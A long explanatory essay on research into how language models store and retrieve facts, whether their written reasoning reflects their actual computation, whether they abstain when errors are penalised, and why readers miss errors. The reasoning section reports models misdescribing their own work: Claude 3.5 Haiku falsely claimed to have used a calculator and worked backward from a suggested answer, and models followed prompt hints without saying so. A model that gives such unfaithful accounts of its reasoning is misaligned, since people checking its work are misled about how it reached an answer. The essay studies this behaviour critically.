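Later work by Geva's group traced how a model retrieves a stored fact. Given "The capital of France is", the earlier layers add many facts about the country to the vector for "France". Attention heads, which move information between tokens, then copy the relevant fact to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the next token. Editing one stored association can leave the others unchanged, which may be why edited models usually state the new fact but fail to draw its consequences.

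Some questions require a model to recall two facts in a row. According to Communications of the ACM, Geva's group asked models questions such as who the mother of the singer of "Superstition" is. The models readily identified Stevie Wonder, but if his name emerged too late in the layers, they failed to identify his mother. Extra layers helped, but larger models still tended to use the first half of their layers on the first fact. A model can therefore have both facts stored and still fail to combine them. Writing "Stevie Wonder" down first helps because the model can then start the second step from its first layer.

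Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the first step, features for Dallas activated features for Texas. In the second, the Texas features combined with features for "capital" to favour "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the output changed to "Sacramento", which would not have happened if the model had only memorised the link from Dallas to Austin. The model also had a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin, and it used both routes at once.

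### Familiar names and invented answers

Claude 3.5 Haiku continued the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball", although Batkin was an invented or at least obscure name. When the researchers asked the same model, in its role as an assistant, which sport Batkin plays, it apologised and wrote that it could find no record of such a sports figure.

Lindsey and colleagues traced this apology to a group of "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default when someone asks the assistant a question. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan's, activates features for known people and known answers. These suppress the "can't answer" features, so the model answers "Basketball". When the researchers activated the known-answer features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess.

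The mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the requested fact is not. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he didn't write. Some of the known-answer features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. It also declined, without any intervention, when asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who had worked on the study.

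*Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) found directions in a model's activations that distinguish athletes and films the model knows from ones it doesn't. A direction is a pattern of changes across the numbers in a vector. By adding or subtracting these directions, researchers made a model refuse questions about known names or invent details about unknown ones. They found the directions with a tool trained on the pretrained model, but the same directions also affected refusals in the chat version. Post-training had apparently repurposed an existing mechanism.

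This helps explain why a model doesn't detect that it lacks a particular fact. The statistical account of hallucination explains only why it lacks rare facts. Checking whether a name is familiar is a rough test of whether the model has the answer. It works for Batkin, about whom the model has no information, but not for an obscure question about somebody famous. Gemini's answer about Pennsylvania could be an error of this kind, since the state is familiar and the deadline changes with each election, but that is a guess about a different model.

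The account is also incomplete. Activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan, and many interventions worked only at strengths far above the features' normal activity.

### A direction for truth

A better safeguard would depend on the answer itself. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark (2023) gave models simple true and false statements, such as sentences placing a city in the right or wrong country, and compared the activations. If $\bar h_{\text{true}}$ and $\bar h_{\text{false}}$ are the average activations for each group, their difference,

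$$\theta = \bar h_{\text{true}} - \bar h_{\text{false}},$$

gives a direction. The further the activations for a new statement lie along $\theta$, the more likely it is to be true. Moving the activations along such a direction could also make a model treat a false statement as true, so the information affected its judgments.

Hadas Orgad and colleagues found that a probe of a model's internal states could sometimes pick out the correct answer when the model's output was wrong. In those cases, the model had useful information about the answer but still gave a false one. However, the patterns varied with how a model encoded its knowledge, so a probe that detects errors on one kind of question may miss them on another.

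A probe of this kind may also be detecting something other than truth. In its training examples, the true statements may also be the ones that people repeat most often, so a direction for "commonly stated" would separate them from false ones equally well. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested two earlier probes and found that they failed to generalise in basic ways, including to sentences containing "not". A probe that labels both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as true is probably responding to the topic or the wording.

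### Concepts that a model can put into words

Models also contain information about how things are arranged in space and time. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark (2023) used probes to read the latitude and longitude of places, and the dates of historical figures, from the activations of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. The way text mentions Lyon and Marseille depends on where they are, and the model retained enough of this information for a probe to place them roughly on a map. Being able to read locations with a probe doesn't establish that the model uses them when someone asks for directions.

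In July 2026, Gurnee and other researchers at Anthropic described a way to find the concepts that a model does consult. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* starts by measuring how a small change in an activation affects what the model may say later. For each layer $\ell$, the researchers averaged this effect over a thousand prompts and many token positions:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t .$$

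Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the activation at the last layer, at the same token or a later one. Applying $J_\ell$ to an activation gives a ranked list of words that the activation generally makes the model more likely to say.

Some of these words never appear in the prompt or the answer. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5's list included "spider". When the researchers replaced the vector for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Similar swaps on 50 two-step questions changed the answer to match the new concept 54 percent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

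The model could also use one stored concept to answer different questions. When researchers replaced the concept "France" with "China", the model gave China's capital, language and continent when asked for each. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps worked in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swaps. They worked best for countries and worst for number words.

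In another experiment, the model read a Spanish passage while the researchers replaced its internal concept "Spanish" with "French". When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The model evidently had information about the language in more than one form, and only one of them affected its answers. The experiment covered only eight passages, but the results were nearly the same for all of them.

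When the researchers suppressed the strongest of these concepts throughout a band of layers, Sonnet 4.5 still did well on multiple-choice exams, but its accuracy on two-step questions fell, almost to zero with the heaviest suppression. It also got much worse at TriviaQA, which asks for plain facts without offering options. The difference between these results resembles the gap that Davidson and colleagues found between recognising an answer and producing it, rather than a separation between stating a fact and using it.

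The method mainly captures concepts that correspond to a single token. Anthropic's researchers developed it on their own models, and *J-Space*, an independent walkthrough, reproduces a small example on an open model. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares the concepts to the small part of brain activity that people can describe and control, but takes no position on whether the models have experiences.

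### Taxis in Manhattan

A model can predict well without having learned the structure of its subject. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models from scratch on directions for Manhattan taxi rides, each consisting of a starting point, a destination and a list of turns. The models were given no map, but nearly all the turns they proposed were legal. A model trained only on shortest routes found the shortest route between new pairs of points 97 percent of the time.

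However, legal turns are weak evidence that a model has a map. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full. If the board is a thousand rows high, a program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, will make a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions, because columns rarely fill up.

The researchers therefore used a test called compression. If two routes lead to the same intersection and the destination is the same, any continuation that is legal after one is legal after the other, so a model with a coherent map should treat them alike. The shortest-route model scored 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers forced it to make an unplanned turn 1 percent of the time, only about two thirds of its routes were still valid, and when they did so half the time, none were. A model trained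 on random wandering did much better but still scored only 0.50 on compression. When the researchers reconstructed a street map from its routes, the map contained impossible streets and flyovers.

The test also worked on ordinary language models. GPT-4 solved every three-person seating puzzle when the clues fixed each person's place. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it often gave different answers about what could follow, and it scored 0.21 on compression.

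Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) looked inside the wandering model in *World Modeling in Transformers* and reached a different conclusion. They could identify nearly every intersection and most of the connecting streets from its activations. They also changed the model's internal position to a different intersection near the destination. Its next turn was correct for the new position in 93 percent of 200 cases, compared with 8 percent when they substituted the features of random intersections.

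| Training rides | Compression score, Vafa and colleagues | Intersections identified with at least 90% accuracy, Beckmann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 0.10 | 12.7% |
| Varied shortest routes | 0.05 | 17.1% |
| Random wandering | 0.50 | 99.6% |

According to the researchers, the wandering model has a good map but sometimes loses track of its position. It packs thousands of intersections into a small part of its activations, so their patterns overlap. Late in a long ride, when the destination is still far away, the signal for the current intersection can become so weak that another intersection's signal takes over. The model then outputs a turn that would be legal at that other intersection. Training rides almost never contained this situation. When the researchers kept reinforcing the correct position, the share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5 to 97.3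 percent, and the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69. This supports their explanation, though 0.69 is well short of a perfect score.

The researchers could still find little of the map in the models trained on shortest routes. These routes contain no wrong turns, so a model trained only on them rarely gets evidence about the streets beside them. Something similar might happen with text that covers the ordinary way of voting by mail thoroughly but barely mentions the exceptions. But Manhattan's streets are a small system with fixed rules, so it is hard to know how far the comparison extends.

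### Present, used and understood

There is now good evidence that the wandering model's internal states mirror Manhattan's streets and that the model relies on those states. It therefore meets the minimal definition of a world model, which gives anyone who thinks understanding requires an internal model a reason to credit it with some understanding of the layout. But a car's satellite navigation also stores and uses a map, and few people would say that it understands Manhattan. Searle's man could carry out the step from Dallas to Texas by hand, as arithmetic, without knowing that either was a place. Swapping features also doesn't settle what they refer to. Researchers label a feature "Texas" because it is active on texts about Texas, and philosophers on both sides of the argument about reference can accept that.

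The methods are more useful for finding out which considerations produced an answer. Lindsey and colleagues described a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant, with high blood pressure and abdominal pain, and asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which one other symptom to ask about. It suggested visual disturbances. Features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active, although the prompt never used the word. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model instead suggested decreased appetite, which fits a gallbladder problem. In another case, a man had swollen ankles and shortness of breath, and the model suggested asking about chest pain. Doctors would ask about chest pain partly because it can be a sign of an immediate threat to life, but the researchers couldn't tell whether that danger had influenced the model's choice.

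### Whether written reasoning records the real process

A model's own explanation, such as a reasoning model's written working (its chain of thought), is much easier to read than the model's internals. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes the ideal as a path $P \to C \to A$, in which information from the prompt $P$ reaches the answer $A$ through the written chain $C$. But a model may also have a direct route from $P$ to $A$, and then the chain can be plausible while having little to do with the answer.

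Lindsey and colleagues found that the steps Claude 3.5 Haiku writes out sometimes match its internal computation and sometimes don't. When it worked out the square root of 0.64, its activations matched the steps it wrote. When it had to find the cosine of 23,423, it wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have, and the researchers found no sign of a real calculation. They call this bullshitting in Frankfurt's sense. In a third case, the model had to find the cosine and multiply it by 5, and the prompt said that a person had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The model divided 4 by 5 and presented the result, 0.8, as the cosine. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the written steps changed to reach the new one.

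Other researchers have found such omissions without looking inside the model, by putting a hint in the prompt and checking whether the chain of thought mentions it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two such studies, in which models frequently followed the hint without mentioning it. It also cites work suggesting that written reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to solve the task. A model that already has the answer from a hint doesn't need to reason, so hint tests may exaggerate how unfaithful models' reasoning is on difficult problems.

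*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), a preprint, tested whether a model's answer depended on individual reasoning steps. The answers of general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus depended on fewer than 18 percent of their steps. For OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini, the figure was 74 to 88 percent on five of six tasks, but only 24 percent on medical questions. A low figure doesn't prove that the steps misdescribe the process. One task was to judge whether a text was positive or negative, and a person with four good reasons for such a judgment would usually stick to it if she lost one.

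Researchers disagree about whether the steps a model writes out are meaningful reasoning. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* reports on a 2024 study in which strings of dots could replace a readable chain of thought, presumably because they gave the model more room to compute. Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University found that replacing correct chains with incorrect or irrelevant ones didn't hurt a model's performance on a formal reasoning task. Kambhampati compares the text to mumbling to jog one's memory, where the exact words hardly matter. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI says that the company's model reasons as a human would. He dismisses an earlier critique of reasoning models by Apple researchers as the result of a training quirk that newer models don't have.

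Kambhampati's results show that the words in a model's written steps can be meaningless, but not that they always are. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed Sonnet 4.5's internal concepts, its answers to school mathematics problems worsened much less if it could write out the steps. The written steps apparently held intermediate results the model would otherwise have had to keep in its activations. Even steps that hold such results may leave out something else that influenced the answer, such as a hint.

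A reader can test a model's explanation by changing the factor it presents as decisive. *Position* (2026) describes roughly this method. If a chain of thought gives a voter's trip abroad as the reason she should apply early, the advice should change when she asks again without mentioning the trip. This test takes more effort than reading the explanation, and the reader may not have the original explanation to test. Quanta Magazine notes that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish their reasoning models' raw chains of thought. For a mathematical proof it announced in May 2026, OpenAI released a summary that two experts had rewritten with another model's help.

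## Tests of whether models weigh the cost of being wrong

An election clerk might guess a ballot deadline in a pub quiz but check it before telling a voter. To test whether a language model is also more cautious when a mistake matters more, researchers tell it that it will lose points for wrong answers, increase the penalty, and count how often it still answers.

### The answering threshold

Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses $L$ points and an abstention scores zero. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, giving it earns on average

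$$p - (1-p)L .$$

This beats the zero for abstaining exactly when

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L} .$$

The right-hand side is the answering threshold. It is zero when errors carry no penalty, which is why ordinary grading rewards guessing. The threshold is 50 percent for a penalty of 1, 75 percent for a penalty of 3, 90 percent for 9, and about 99 percent for 100.

If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 9, a model that answers 100 questions and gets 60 right scores 60 − 360 = −300. It would have scored zero by answering none. If it answered only 30 and got 29 right, it would score 29 − 9 = 20. To choose those 30, the model must have a rough idea of how likely it is to be right on each question, and it must answer only when that likelihood is above the 90% threshold. A bad score can come from failing at either.

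An examiner can create the same incentive without a penalty by giving one point for a right answer, nothing for a wrong one, and partial credit, $t$, for abstaining. Answering then gives a higher expected score than abstaining when the probability of being right, $p$, is greater than $t$. The best decisions are therefore the same with a credit of 0.75 for abstaining as with a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer.

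### Penalties of up to 100 points

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a test called RiskEval around this rule. They gave ten models questions from GSM8K (school mathematics), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and Humanity's Last Exam, or HLE (expert-level questions that these models mostly got wrong). The models ranged from small ones such as GPT-5-nano to Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2. Each prompt stated the scoring rule, allowed the reply "ABSTAIN" and asked for a numerical confidence. The models had to work out the threshold themselves. Only the penalty changed, from 0.1 to 100 points.

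The models answered almost every question, whether the penalty for a wrong answer was 0.1 or 100. A model that weighed the penalty would have answered nearly everything at 0.1, where answering is worthwhile above about 9 percent confidence, and very little of HLE at 100. The models' stated confidence also stayed the same, as it should, because the penalty doesn't affect whether an answer is right.

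The researchers then applied the threshold themselves, replacing a model's answer with an abstention if its stated confidence fell below it. The table gives results on HLE for penalties of 10 or more. Scores are divided by $1+L$ to make different penalties comparable, so a model that answers every question scores its accuracy minus the threshold.

| | Average stated confidence | Decisions that fit it | Score, own decisions | Score, threshold applied from outside |
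|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 19% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 91% | 15% | −0.853 | −0.169 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 76% | 12% | −0.610 | −0.033 |

All ten models improved but still scored below zero. GPT-5-nano improved most, probably because it is 51 percent confident on average and so rarely answers when it needs more than 90 percent confidence to do so. Never answering would have scored slightly higher. The GPQA results are better evidence that stated confidence is useful, because GPT-5-nano's score, averaged over all penalties, rose from 0.156 to 0.264, and not answering can't explain that rise.

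One weakness is the prompt's wording, which allowed abstention but also asked the model to "provide your best answer". That could reasonably be read as an instruction to answer. Wang and colleagues also tried a version that kept this phrase but clearly told the models to use their confidence to decide, and to abstain if they weren't confident enough. The models' behaviour hardly changed.

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) found much the same in eleven models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. They set penalties from 1 to 100 for wrong answers on school mathematics, medical exam questions and GPQA. The models typically abstained less than 1 percent of the time and got more than 10 percent of the answers wrong. At a penalty of 100, even a 2 percent error rate is too high to justify answering everything.

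### Four frontier models that did respond

Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to include the scoring rule with every question, a format they call an open rubric. They reason that students guess more on an exam that doesn't penalize errors than they would in daily life, and can do so because they know which situation they are in. A model that isn't given the rule has to treat every question the same way. If the rule is in the prompt, a good model can guess when errors aren't penalized and hold back when they are, and developers no longer lower a model's score by making it cautious.

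They tried this on SimpleQA with the four models from their safeguard experiment. At a threshold of 75 percent, for instance, the prompt told the model to abstain if its probability of being correct was below 75 percent and said that abstention would earn 75 percent credit. A penalty of one point was enough to show a difference:

| Score with a penalty of 1 | Rule not stated | Rule stated | Rule stated, with safeguard |
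|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

With the rule stated, the safeguard of asking twice and abstaining if the answers disagree raised every model's score at every penalty, including zero. (At zero, the model used its two attempts to pick the better answer.)

All four models abstained more as the threshold rose, with one exception along the way, but the increase was far too small. At thresholds of 75 and 90 percent, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so a program that always answered "I don't know" would have scored higher.

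It is unclear why these models responded when the RiskEval models didn't. They are larger, but they also had an easier task, because the prompt named the threshold and told them what to do below it. Other experiments had results between these two. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) cites work by Wu and colleagues in which frontier models refused more multiple-choice questions as the penalty grew, though less than the scoring rule called for. It also cites Kumaran and colleagues, who found that large models abstained more as the threshold rose, but that GPT-4o declined 47 percent of questions even at a threshold of 10 percent, where a model should answer any question it has at least a one-in-ten chance of getting right.

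### Abstaining more without weighing anything

Moon, an independent researcher, published his study in November 2026. He separated a model's willingness to abstain from its response to the threshold. His main experiment used twelve versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion weights, saved at three stages of post-training, and 500 short factual questions. Some prompts contained only the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues had used. Others added one line: "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table shows how often the models abstained on average:

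| | No rule | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.75 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the added line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the added line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At a threshold of 0.75, adding the line raised abstention from 20 to 91 percent. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it, although a higher threshold should raise abstention.

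With the added line, the models were just as reluctant to answer at 0.5 as at 0.75, even though at 0.5 an answer with a 60 percent chance of being right is worth giving. The figures for 0.75 alone therefore don't show that the line made the models careful. OLMo 3 declined 483 of the 500 questions under the added line, although it got 32 percent of those questions right when it had to answer them. An abstention rate measured at a single penalty can't show whether a model is weighing the penalty or declining out of habit, so a tester has to change the penalty and keep everything else the same.

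The added line both names abstention as a reply and forbids longer answers. Moon tried each separately at 0.75. Asking for a brief answer lowered abstention to 9 percent, while permitting abstention, with no threshold, raised it to 55 percent, so the permission seems to matter most. A model that already abstains 93 percent of the time can't abstain much more, but four other models, which abstained between 38 and 66 percent of the time under the added line, had room to, and their rates rose by at most 3.4 points.

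Some individual decisions were also inconsistent. A person who is 80 percent sure should answer at a threshold of 75 percent and decline at 90, but never the reverse. On average, a model declined at one threshold and answered at a higher one for 13.5 percent of questions. This could be excused only if the stated threshold changed how sure the model was, or if some of its decisions were noise.

Moon also tested the models without requiring them to judge their own accuracy. He showed each model its own answer, told it the probability that the answer was correct, stated the rule, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the models averaged 0.037. The average rose to 0.182 when he posed the problem in the abstract, without the question and answer, so trouble with the arithmetic does not fully explain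 the low score. Qwen3-14B, one of the larger models he tried, scored 0.46 when told the probability that its own answer was correct. But when it had to judge that probability itself, raising the threshold changed its abstention rate by only 3.4 points.

Applying the threshold from outside the model worked here too, within limits. Moon had each model estimate whether its own answer was true, corrected the estimates using questions with known answers, and released an answer only if the corrected estimate exceeded the threshold. He released 46 percent of the answers at a threshold of 0.5, 17 percent at 0.75 and 4 percent at 0.9. But when he corrected the estimates using one collection of trivia questions and applied them to another, the models could again score worse than if they had given no answers. An operator using this method needs questions with known answers that are similar to the ones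 people will ask.

### Training models to hold back

If models answer too readily because training rewards answers, different rewards might change that. Mohamadi and colleagues changed the rewards in a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. During reinforcement learning, the model earns one point for a right answer, gets nothing for "I don't know", and loses a fixed number of points for a wrong answer. They trained copies of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on "knights and knaves" puzzles, in which the solver must work out who always lies and who always tells the truth. Each of the six copies had a different penalty for wrong answers.

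With no penalty for wrong answers, the model got about 15 percent of the puzzles wrong and almost never declined to answer. With a penalty of 1, errors fell below 2 percent, and the model declined about 10 percent of the easier puzzles and 60 percent of the harder ones. With a penalty of 10, it at one point declined 97 percent of the easier puzzles, but by the end it declined only 10 percent of them. With a penalty of 20, it ended up declining every puzzle.

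The recovery at a penalty of 10 is good evidence that these models learned to choose when to answer, since a model that had only learned to abstain more often would not be expected to start answering the easy puzzles again. A larger model showed a similar trade-off on competition mathematics. Its wrong answers fell from 11.4 to 2.75 percent as the penalty increased from 0 to 10, while its abstentions rose from almost none to 34 percent.

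In these experiments, though, the developer decided how much errors mattered and trained each copy accordingly. The copy trained without a penalty averaged 0.84 points per puzzle when errors carried no penalty and −2.36 when each error lost 20 points, but its training did not include telling it the penalty. An assistant that answers both quiz questions and dosage questions would have to adjust by itself. Mohamadi and colleagues tried to teach a single model to do this by stating a different penalty in each mathematics prompt and rewarding it accordingly. Its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points across the penalties, compared with 34 percentage points across the separately trained copies. A model trained throughout on the average penalty did slightly better.

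*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (October 2026) offers a partial explanation. This kind of reinforcement learning compares each response with other responses to the same question. Let $\tau$ be the threshold stated in the prompt, and let $c_i$ be 1 if response $i$ is right and 0 if it is wrong. An answer earns $c_i - \tau$ and an abstention earns zero. If every response in a group is an answer, the training signal for response $i$ is

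$$(c_i - \tau) - \text{average of } (c_j - \tau) \text{ over the others} = c_i - \text{average of } c_j ,$$

and $\tau$ has disappeared. The model learns about the cost of errors only from questions on which it sometimes answers and sometimes abstains, and a model that nearly always answers produces few of those.

The paper reports twelve training runs with Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model. In some runs, the reward depended on the threshold stated in the prompt. In others, the prompt stated a threshold, but the reward was always calculated as if it were 0.75. Raising the stated threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 reduced the share of questions the model answered by 2.0 percentage points in the first group and 2.2 in the second, so this slight response can't be credited to the reward. The first group had better average scores, but scores varied so much between runs that the difference may be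 chance.

Training a separate program to decide which answers to release worked better. On trivia questions, it raised the share of answers released from 20 to 31 percent and lowered the share of those that were wrong from 23 to 14.5 percent. On a second set of questions, which it had not been trained on, it still scored lower than it would have by releasing no answers.

Moon also trained OLMo 3 to answer or abstain according to a stated threshold. A version trained on two thresholds answered 31 percent of questions at 0.5, which it had practised, but only 17 percent at the more lenient 0.3, where it should have answered more. A version trained on four thresholds did answer more questions as the threshold became more lenient. But in both versions, the caution depended on the wording of the prompt. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to prompts with a threshold of 0.75 raised the share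 of questions that the first version answered from 1 percent to more than 93 percent, even though a request for brevity doesn't change the consequences of an error.

### Putting a price on each error

In ordinary use, nobody states a penalty for a wrong answer, so a developer who wants an assistant to consider consequences has to specify how in some other way. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. Kalai and colleagues summarise the Spec as ranking a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, and they call this ranking vague. The ranking alone doesn't determine how confident a model should be before it answers, because the order is the same whether an error loses a hundredth of a point or a hundred points, so a model could follow it and still guess at the capacity of an elevator.

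In *UtilityBench*, Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to measure how much harm a wrong response to a question would do. Their benchmark has 15,000 questions. Half have a verifiable answer, and half should be refused or queried, for example because they lack necessary information or rest on a false premise. The researchers showed language models four questions at a time and had them pick those where a wrong response would do the most and the least harm. They then used a statistical model to turn many such choices into a harm score $L_i$ for each question, and people checked a selection.

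Refusing an answerable question also has a cost, $C_R$, because the person then has to take it somewhere else. Answering question $i$ now pays when

$$p_i \ge \frac{L_i - C_R}{1 + L_i} .$$

Lei and colleagues mostly set $C_R$, the penalty for declining to answer, at 2. If the penalty for an error is 9, the confidence threshold for answering is then 70 percent, compared with 90 percent if declining carried no penalty. This version of the rule accounts for the fact that someone at a county office who sends every caller away is no help either.

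They ran 20 models on the benchmark with the same hint about refusing and summarised the results on a scale from 0 (worst possible) to 1:

| | Answerable questions right | Other questions refused | Utility score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 61% | 80% | 0.735 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75% | 62% | 0.730 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 62% | 92% | 0.823 |

GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy on answerable questions was 14 points higher than GPT-5's, but its overall score was slightly lower because it also answered many questions that it should have refused. Turning on extended reasoning similarly raised accuracy and lowered the rate of justified refusals in all four models tested. The overall score improved in one, barely changed in two, and fell from 0.748 to 0.691 in MiMo V2.5.

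UtilityBench shows that accuracy is a poor guide to the harm a model's errors would do, but the benchmark is weaker evidence about whether any model weighs that harm. Gemini 3.6 Flash lost less than GPT-5.6 Sol in the subjects with the largest penalties for errors, but it also answered fewer questions overall, 43 percent compared with 67 percent. A model that was equally cautious about algebra homework and drug doses would get the same benefit, especially since half the questions call for refusal. Language models also set the penalties, so a model could lose points for disagreeing with them about what is dangerous.

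### What the penalties can and cannot show

An agent that weighed penalties perfectly could still do badly on these tests if it misjudged its own accuracy. On HLE, GPT-4.1-mini stated an average confidence of 91 percent, and its stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by 84 points on average. If we take the 91 percent at face value, answering at a penalty of 9 was the correct decision, and the very low score came from not knowing how often it was wrong. At a penalty of 100, however, 91 percent confidence is too low to justify answering. An answering rate that stays the same as the penalty rises is therefore better evidence that a model ignores the penalty than a low score is. By that standard, Moon's small models mostly ignored it, while the four models that Kalai and colleagues tested responded to it but were overconfident.

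The wording of answers suggests that overconfidence is common. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged only 25 percent of their wrong answers. They hedged 11 percent of their right ones, so hedging was some indication of error, but 40 percent of the unhedged answers were also wrong. When a question left out something essential, such as whom or what it was about, the models that answered anyway pointed out the gap or stated their assumption only about 6 percent of the time. A voter who asks for "the deadline" without naming a state or a form could easily get a date with no mention of which state or form it applies to.

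Many of the models in these experiments are also small or no longer current. Moon found that in three model families the larger model followed a supplied probability more closely. At a threshold of 0.75, one 32-billion-weight model scored better than it would have by never answering. Newer products can be much more restrained without any instruction. On Artificial Analysis's closed-book test, Gemini 4 Carbon made so few errors that it would have scored about 14 points per hundred questions even with a 9-point penalty for each error, while Claude Fable 5.1 would have scored about −130. It is therefore no longer safe to assume that a leading model does worse than silence when the penalty for errors is high. But as far as that test can show, Carbon's restraint was the same for every question, and nobody told it what the penalty would be.

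The largest gap in these tests is between losing points and causing harm. A model might disregard points, since losing them harms nobody, and still be careful about overdoses because the text it learned from is full of warnings about them. *ContextAdapt* (2026) gives this some support. It described high-stakes and low-stakes situations to twelve models and judged whether they acted appropriately on values such as honesty and confidentiality. The models did so 93.7 percent of the time when the stakes were high and 83.4 percent when they were low. The stakes evidently made a difference, but the effect was very uneven. In one set of scenarios, ten of the twelve models did worse at high stakes, and Gemma 3 27B fell from 92.5 to 30 percent. The scenarios also concern how to treat people and institutions rather than what to do when unsure of a fact.

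Models may show the opposite pattern when they communicate factual uncertainty. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Jackson and colleagues, who found that models were less likely to explain probabilities when a scenario was more severe or the user sounded anxious. People in those situations most need to know how certain the answer is. The models may be imitating the way people comfort someone who is frightened.

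A closer test would ask for Pennsylvania's ballot deadline once for a quiz and once for a voter who has no other way to vote. The model should also be able to look the date up, an option that the penalty tests leave out. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, and checking always gives the right date but loses 0.3 points for time and trouble, leaving 0.7. Someone who is 80 percent sure earns 0.8 on average by guessing when errors carry no penalty, so checking isn't worth it. If an error loses one point, guessing earns only 0.6 on average, so checking is better. If the model looked the date up more often for the voter than for the quiz, that would be a sign that it weighs the voter's situation.

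## Experiments on why readers and reviewers miss errors

If a model answers just as readily when a mistake would do harm, someone else has to catch the mistake. Products usually leave this to the reader, such as a voter who should check a date or a doctor who should correct a drafted reply before sending it. Several recent experiments measure how well people catch mistakes, and older psychology research suggests why they find it hard.

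### Ease of reading as a sign of truth

Processing fluency is how easy a piece of information feels to take in. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, explain that people may learn to treat this ease as a sign of truth because the two often go together in everyday life. This usually serves people well, but it misleads them when the ease comes from something unrelated to truth.

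Repetition is the best-studied example. In 1977, Lynn Hasher and colleagues asked people to rate the truth of plausible statements over three sessions, including the false claim that the capybara is the largest of the marsupials. Ratings rose for statements people had seen before, whether they were true or false. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. In one of Hassan and Barber's experiments, 51 people read trivia and rated only how interesting it was. A week later, they rated how truthful statements were from 1 to 6, giving familiar ones an average of 4.49 and new ones 3.76. Other researchers have found the effect even after warning people that the source was unreliable, and with statements that contradict common knowledge, such as that the leopard is the fastest land animal. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues,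 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants.

It is less clear that easily legible print has the same effect. In *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth* (1999), Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed 229 students sentences that placed a city in a country. The students judged a sentence true more often when it appeared in blue or red than in a paler colour. But in two new experiments, reported in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments* (2025), Aktepe and Heck found that people read high-contrast statements faster but were no more likely to judge them true.

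These experiments tested repetition and dark ink rather than well-written prose, but a theory by Christian Unkelbach and Sarah Rom may explain why their results would also apply to language models. They propose that a statement feels fluent when its parts already belong together in the reader's memory, as "student" and "teacher" do but "sailor" and "secretary" don't. A language model favours words that often occur together, so even its false statements should tend to feel fluent. For example, "Pennsylvania", "mail ballot" and "3 November" belong together in an election year, even in a sentence that connects them wrongly. This is an inference, since none of these experiments used text from a language model.

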